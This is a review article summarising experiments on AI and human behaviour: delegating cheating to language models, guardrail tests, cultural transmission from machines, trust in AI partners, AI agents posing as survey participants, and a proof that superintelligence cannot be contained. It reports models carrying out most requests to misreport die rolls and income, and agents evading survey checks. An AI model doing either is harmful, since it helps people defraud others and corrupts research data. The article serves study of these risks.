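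The drop from 95% to 75% under explicit rules is harder to explain. The researchers had not predicted it, since they expected people to find writing a dishonest rule about as uncomfortable as lying themselves. Vagueness cannot explain the drop, because these participants spelled out every false report. Delegating may in itself make cheating easier, or writing one general rule may be easier than telling several separate lies. The experiments do not show which. The team also asked participants about guilt and other moral emotions, which might have revealed their moral discomfort directly, but found no clear pattern. Reduced moral discomfort is therefore a plausible explanation for the results, but nobody has yet confirmed it by measuring it.

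### Who refuses to cheat?

Large language models accept ordinary sentences, so the researchers could give people and machines the same instructions. They asked 390 principals to write one set of instructions for a human agent and one for a machine. The principals said that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, roughly as many as with explicit rules and far fewer than with the dial. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* quotes one participant who told the agent to do the right thing but added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

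There was no detectable difference between what people asked of machines and of other people. A separate tax game did show a small difference. In that game, 695 people earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, and 35% of whatever they declared went to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted a human agent to declare 85.0% of their income and a machine to declare 82.9%. Köbis and colleagues point out that two percentage points would be a lot of money for a real tax office, but the effect is small compared with the dial's.

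The agents differed much more than the requests. The researchers passed the instructions to GPT-4 and to new groups of people, without saying whether the principal had been writing for a human or a machine. Human agents could earn a bonus by doing what the principal wanted. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* gives these rates of obedience to requests for maximum cheating:

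| Task | Human agents | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Die roll | 42% | 93% |
| Tax | 26% | 61% |

When told to declare none of the income in the tax game, GPT-4 and the human agents were equally likely to declare all of it (35% each). The human agents often compromised by declaring part of it (39%), but GPT-4 rarely did (4%), so they differed mostly in whether they obeyed partly or fully.

The human agents also risked losing at most 50 cents by refusing in the die-roll task, and an employee who might lose a job could be more obedient. Still, machines can cause harm without being worse than every human accomplice. If delegation becomes easy and common, total cheating can rise even if each principal asks for no more of it than before.

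### What the guardrails achieved

The team then tested guardrails, which are messages or rules meant to stop an AI system from doing something. Without guardrails, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98% of the requests that principals had written asking machines to cheat fully on the die rolls, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%. The researchers tried three messages: a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity, a statement that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and a flat ban ("You are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances"). They placed each message either in the standing instructions that a company gives its model or at the end of the user's message.

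GPT-4 mostly reported honestly after any of the six combinations. The three newer models still mostly cheated after all of them except the ban at the end of the user's message. The ban in that position was also the most effective option in the tax game, though milder messages placed there worked fairly well too, except on Llama.

Such a ban is a weak defence because someone who wants to cheat will not add it. A company would have to insert it automatically and write a different one for every kind of dishonesty. A general message in the standing instructions would be more practical, but it worked poorly on the newer models. Köbis and colleagues suggest that companies may have trained those models more heavily to please users, though they did not test this. They also propose that designers avoid interfaces that let people claim ignorance, and always let people do the task themselves, which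 74% of participants said they would prefer in future.

### How far do the results reach?

Agne Kajackaite, a behavioural economist at the University of Milan who was not involved in the research, told Scientific American that it was "well executed" and had "high statistical power". She was most interested in the finding that people cheat more when they don't have to ask for it bluntly. Earlier research had shown that lying hurts people's self-image, and she thought that merely nudging someone else to lie, especially a machine, might hurt it less.

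The experiments had statistical power, but their stakes were unrealistically small. The ten die rolls added up to 35 out of a possible 60, so complete dishonesty earned 25 cents more than honesty. Some people may cheat for 25 cents because it seems harmless but would never falsify a tax return, while others may cheat only for a larger sum, such as a thousand dollars. The die-roll task is worth taking seriously because behaviour in it predicted fare dodging and deceptive selling in earlier research, but the people in that research did the lying themselves. The experiments also left out collusion, and all the participants were in the United States.

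The results on models' obedience are more dated than those on the people who delegate to them, because newer models have replaced all four that the team tested. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) found that reasoning before answering makes newer open models, including Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, more honest in moral dilemmas. This is encouraging but indirect evidence, since a model that avoids deception in its own choices might still carry out a user's request to cheat. The 93% figure is for GPT-4 and is not an estimate for current models. Progress in AI does not make the experiments with the dial and the rules obsolete, because they used programs of a few simple steps and measured what people asked for.

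Delegation can also improve behaviour. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) discusses the 2025 study alongside experiments in which people bargained more fairly, or were better at reaching a shared goal, when they acted through a program chosen or written in advance. This is probably because a program commits its owner to a plan and prevents them from changing it midway out of anger or disappointment. Han and colleagues propose to model how such habits of delegation spread through a population. Iyad Rahwan co-wrote the article, so it is only partly an example of outsiders taking up the Center's work.

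In *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, Ao and Wu (2026), who are outside the Center, ask what would happen if people could choose an AI agent that cannot cheat. They cite both the 2021 review and the *Nature* study. In their model, pairs of people play a prisoner's dilemma, in which both gain by cooperating but each gains more by exploiting a cooperative partner. Some people are selfish, and others cooperate if they expect the same in return. Each player chooses either a "moral" AI that can only cooperate or an unrestricted one, and the other player can see the choice.

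The moral AI helps at first because it lets well-meaning people make a promise that others can believe. But selfish players can also see that promise and exploit it. Ao and Wu assume that preferences which earn more money become more common, so cooperative people grow rarer until nobody wants the moral AI. In the *Nature* study, by contrast, the interface changes what a given person is willing to do. The decline in cooperation in Ao and Wu's model also depends on people having to deal with whomever they meet. If they can refuse partners who use an unrestricted AI, one possible outcome is that everyone adopts the moral one and selfish people lose their advantage.

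## What happens when machines join whole groups and societies?

Most of the experiments on dishonesty paired one person with one machine. But people also copy each other, so what one person picks up from a machine can spread to people who never used it. *Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023), whose 15 authors included Nussberger and Bonnefon, proposes a framework for studying this. It defines culture as information that people get from others and that can affect their behaviour. Cultures evolve, much as species do, through variation, transmission and selection, and *Machine culture* argues that machines now change all three.

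- *Variation* is the range of ideas in circulation. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, partly with a move that, by the program's own estimate, a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing. The quality of professional play had barely improved since 1950, but it rose sharply after the match. Players copied some of AlphaGo's moves and also developed new ones of their own.
- *Transmission* is how ideas pass from one person to another. A chatbot trained on human writing passes on what is in it to a student who asks for help with homework.
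- *Selection* is which ideas people take up. If two people like the same films, a recommender system may suggest to one of them a book that the other enjoyed.

Earlier technologies also changed culture. The printing press, for example, transformed its transmission. The claim that intelligent machines transform all three processes at once is hard to test, because few parts of culture can be scored. Go is unusual because a strong program can rate professional moves going back to 1950.

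### A strategy that outlasted the machines

In their 2025 experiment, Brinkmann and colleagues recreated something like the Go story with 1,155 people. Each player moved ten times through a network of 12 points, and each move won or lost a set amount. The networks contained a trap for cautious players, because the largest rewards lay behind several small losses. The best possible scores were:

- avoiding losses: 10 × 200 = 2,000 points
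- accepting three losses first: 3 × (−50) + 7 × 400 = 2,650 points

The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. Half were entirely human. In the other half, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines, which learned by trial and error. In five minutes of practice, people got through six networks and the machines got through 1,000.

From the second generation on, players saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and picked one to learn from. They knew that some players might be machines, but not which ones. They watched and repeated their chosen player's solutions to four networks, tried each network themselves, and then solved four new ones for the next generation to watch. Nobody saw the same network twice, so memorising a route did not help.

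Only one of the 600 people in the all-human populations discovered the strategy of accepting early losses, and four others learned it from that person. In nine of the 15 mixed populations, people used the strategy in every later generation. In the other six, they learned it from the machines but lost it before the experiment ended. In the generation that could learn directly from machines, 90% of people chose a machine to learn from.

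Over the four later generations, people in the mixed populations scored on average 309 points more than those in the all-human ones. The lead was 405 points in the generation right after the machines and 229 in the last one, although the uncertainty ranges of these two figures overlap. In each of these generations, about 30% to 50% of the players in mixed populations wrote that they accepted losses on purpose, though they knew that nobody would pass their notes on.

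Brinkmann and colleagues argue that a machine's discovery lasts if it meets three conditions. People must be unlikely to find it themselves, able to learn it and pass it on, and able to see that it works better. The experiment met all three conditions but did not vary them, so it could not show that each one matters.

A computer simulation filled part of that gap by varying how hard the best strategy was to find and to pass on. Machines gave a lasting benefit only when the strategy was very hard for people to find but only moderately hard to pass on. Learners also had to copy the best performer they could see; when they copied someone at random, adding machines did not help the strategy survive. These results support the third condition, but only in a model with three fixed strategies and a clear ranking among them.

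The researchers also had to tune the task to get the effect. In pilots, people found simple strategies without help and could not learn long, precise ones. The team discarded about 9% of the networks because avoiding losses led to a higher score in them. Every player could also see who was scoring well, whereas people who take investment or parenting advice from a chatbot may not learn for years, if ever, whether it was good. The experiment is strong evidence that people can keep using a machine's discovery after the machine is gone, but it doesn't show how often they will.

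### Choosing an AI partner

*Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, including Nussberger, Soraperra and Bonnefon, 2025) reports three studies with 975 people in Britain and the United States. Participants chose whom to trust with money, rather than whom to learn from as in the previous experiment.

In each round, a "selector" had 10 points and could keep them or give them to one of two candidates. Any points given tripled, and the chosen candidate returned anything from 0 to 30 of them. Before deciding, the selector could send both candidates the same question and read their answers. Players were anonymous and regrouped each round, so no candidate could build a personal reputation. In the mixed groups, half the candidates were bots running on GPT-4o. The researchers told the bots the rules but gave them no strategy.

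In the first study, the bots were better partners, returning 19.1 points on average compared with 11.4 for the human candidates. They also wrote longer messages (120 characters against 48), so a selector who always chose the longer answer would have picked a bot in 95% of the rounds that included one. But selectors didn't know that bots were playing and did not notice this pattern. They expected similar returns from both, because they gave human candidates some of the credit for the bots' generosity and blamed bots for the humans' stinginess.

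The second study told everyone that some candidates might be bots, and in one condition it labelled them. Selectors' choices were:

| Condition | Rounds | Chose a bot | Chose a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, no labels | All nine analysed | 41% | 45% |
| Study 2, labels | First two of ten | 36% | 53% |
| Study 2, labels | Last five of ten | 54% | 39% |

In the remaining rounds, selectors kept their points. Selectors did not expect bots to return less, so expected profit does not explain their early preference for humans. With labels, they could learn which kind of partner returned more. *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, a conference paper by Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues on the first two studies, reports that labels cut the points selectors lost through poor choices from 3.9 to 2.7 a round.

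The third study extended the game to 18 rounds and again found that labelled bots started behind and then overtook the humans. Unlabelled bots also pulled ahead this time, but selectors in that condition increasingly kept their points instead of trusting anyone. The human candidates hardly tried to compete, and in the second study they even returned less as selectors turned to the bots.

"Trustworthy" here means generous with points. Five other leading language models behaved much like GPT-4o when given the same instructions. But a company could instruct its agent to keep as much as possible, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that future agents may behave differently.

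### When the label is all that differs

Two 2026 experiments by outside researchers separated the effect of an AI label from the effect of behaviour. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 people in the United States bargained in groups of three over how to split 12 points. Any two players could make a deal and leave the third with nothing. The screen labelled some players as AI, although all were people.

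In mixed groups, players labelled as AI earned about 18% less per round (£0.73 against £0.88). Others left them out of deals slightly more often, but about 71% of the gap came from worse terms in the deals they did join. The gap showed little sign of narrowing over ten rounds. It was also about as large when the instructions described the AI as acting for a human, so a person who sends an AI to negotiate might earn less as a result.

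*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) found no such penalty. The 236 participants played in groups of three people and one simple program, which the researchers labelled as either human or AI. Each player received 100 tokens a round and decided how many to put into a shared pot, which grew by half before everyone split it equally. Contributions depended mainly on what the group had put in before. Any effect of the label was probably smaller than 5 tokens.

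The results most likely differed because players in the shared-pot game saw only the group's total, so they could not reward or punish the supposed AI, while players in the bargaining game could single it out. Visibility may also explain why the labelled bots in Jiang and colleagues' game recovered, since they returned more and selectors could see it. The "AI" players in the bargaining game were ordinary people, so they had no such advantage to show.

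This explanation comes from comparing different games, and nobody has tested it within a single one. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) add some support for the idea that knowing matters. In their two-player games, people became less fair, trusting and cooperative when they knew ChatGPT had taken over their partner's decision, but not when they were unsure.

### Are the participants still people?

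The transmission experiment, the partner game and both outside studies recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays volunteers to take part in research. This works only if the volunteers answer for themselves. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, warned that many may not. Nussberger was one of the four equal lead authors. They describe three problems:

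- People use a language model for part of a study, for example to translate a question or polish an answer.
- People hand the whole study to an AI agent that reads the pages and clicks through them.
- People answer for themselves but behave differently because they suspect that their partner is a machine.

The researchers had run into this themselves. In one pilot study, 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open question, and some of the answers had plainly come from a chatbot. Copying does not prove that someone used AI, so 45% is not an estimate of how many did. For the main study, the team blocked copying and pasting. They also added a question with an instruction to mention hazelnuts, written in white text that only software would read, and 1.6% of participants mentioned them. A few participants who passed the team's checks still gave identical nonsensical answers.

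Stricter checks can also make matters worse, because they remind people that machines may be present. Rilla and colleagues therefore recommend combining measures such as spoken answers, instructions in pictures or video, and stronger checks by the recruitment websites.

A follow-up, *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues, 2026), tested nine AI agents on a survey that 3,242 Americans had also completed. Each agent took it 40 times. Three ran on the researchers' own computer for the cost of electricity, and the others cost between $0.04 and $1.81 per survey. The survey paid people £0.75, so several agents could have made a profit.

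Every agent failed at least one check, but no single check reliably caught all of them. The agents differed most from people in their free-text answers, especially the cheapest agents. The agents ran in early 2026, and several used small or older models, so newer agents may be harder to detect.

According to estimates, AI agents still make up a small share of participants on most recruitment websites. In the partner game, the human candidates' messages were less than half as long as the bots', which is also somewhat reassuring because the gap would probably have been smaller if many people had been pasting in a chatbot's answers. Comparing message lengths is of little use in experiments where people only click on numbers.

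### Can one program check all the others?

Cebrian and five co-authors, including Rahwan, asked whether a perfect check on machines could exist even in theory. Their proof that it cannot appeared as a preprint, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), and then in a journal in 2021. It uses the halting problem, the question of whether a program with a given input will stop or run forever.

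Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it stops or runs forever. If one could, somebody could write a program that applies the procedure to its own code, then runs forever if the answer is "stops" and stops if the answer is "runs forever", so the procedure would be wrong about that program.

Alfonseca and colleagues showed that a perfect harm checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible:

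1. Suppose a checker could always tell whether running a program would harm people.
2. Take any program and input, and write a new program that first runs the old one in isolation and then carries out a harmful action.
3. The new program does harm only if the old one stops, because otherwise it never reaches the harmful action.
4. The checker's answer about the new program would therefore reveal whether the old one stops. No checker can do this for every program, so no perfect harm checker exists.

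The proof has little to do with intelligence and applies equally to phone apps. It rules out a single method that gives the right answer for every possible program. It does not rule out proving that a particular program is safe, and people already verify some ordinary programs. It also does not rule out a cautious checker that blocks everything it cannot prove safe, because the article's definition of containment covers only checkers that let all harmless programs run.

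Alfonseca and colleagues accept that engineers can verify restricted kinds of software, such as train-scheduling programs. They argue that this won't help with a superintelligence, which would have to run any program and respond to the whole state of the world. That is a serious practical objection, but it depends on what people choose to build, and the theorem doesn't show that every useful, powerful system is impossible to check.

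### Which warnings should a regulator read first?

Regulators may receive more reports of AI risks than they can investigate. In *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025) simulated a regulator that could handle about half of its workload. Each month, the regulator received an average of 25 reports from ordinary users, 12 from organised public testing and 5 from experts.

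The simulation gave each report a priority score, log(1 + accessibility × damage), where accessibility runs from 0 to 1 and measures how easily someone could run into the problem or exploit it. Suppose an expert reports an obscure flaw with accessibility 0.2 and damage 1,000, and a user reports a common one with 0.7 and 150. The expert's report scores log(201), or 5.3, and the user's scores log(106), or 4.7, so the expert's goes first. The researchers ran 100 simulations of each of four policies:

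| How the regulator chose reports | Average potential damage of those it handled |
|---|---|
| In order of arrival | 181 |
| At random | 205 |
| Highest priority first | 559 |
| High priority, balanced across types of risk | 458 |

The damage units are arbitrary, so only the comparison matters. As expected, ranking by priority directed the regulator to much more serious risks. It also shifted attention from users towards experts, whose reports the researchers had assumed would involve more damage.

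Cebrian and colleagues then let the people who send reports react to how the regulator handled them. A group had less incentive to send more reports if the regulator handled a smaller share of them than the group expected. Experts' incentive to report rose, while that of users and public testers fell. Security problems became rarer, but problems with content moderation and everyday use came back. A regulator could mistake users' silence for a lack of problems.

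The researchers assumed this discouragement in their model and did not observe it. They also tried the ranking on 152,296 real ChatGPT conversations that contained toxic content, but those were not reports to a regulator, so nobody was waiting for a regulator to reply. The simulation shows how a sensible ranking could lead some people to stop reporting. Testing whether this happens would require records of who stops after being ignored.

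### Which humans does "human level" mean?

A claim that an AI system has reached "human level" depends on which humans took the test, and they are often students or online volunteers. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), Cebrian and 13 co-authors proposed measuring difficulty against the whole world's population instead. A question would be at level 1 if one person in ten could answer it, level 2 if one in a hundred could, and level 3 if one in a thousand could.

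Nobody has tested a sample of the whole world, so the researchers asked language models to estimate how such a sample would do. They gave a model a question, the success rate of a known group and a description of that group, and asked how a different population would do. To check the method, they gave models the results of one subgroup of test takers, such as the younger participants, and had them predict the results of everyone who took the test.

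On a set of reasoning puzzles, the predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 points when assuming that everyone did as well as the subgroup. On TIMSS, an international school test in mathematics and science, the models were off by 12 to 16 points. Their predictions correlated with the real results at about 0.5 to 0.7, compared with about 0.83 for the subgroups' own scores, so by that measure the models' adjustments made the estimates worse.

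Romero and colleagues also found that existing difficulty scales for AI tests are uneven. Each step up the scale for how much material a task involves made success about 32 times rarer, while a step up the comprehension scale made almost no difference. Reaching level 4 would therefore not be equally impressive on both scales.

The size of these corrections depends on the models' estimates for the world population, which nobody can yet check directly. The weak results on TIMSS matter because it has a more international mix of participants than the other test, and the researchers found that errors grew with cultural distance.
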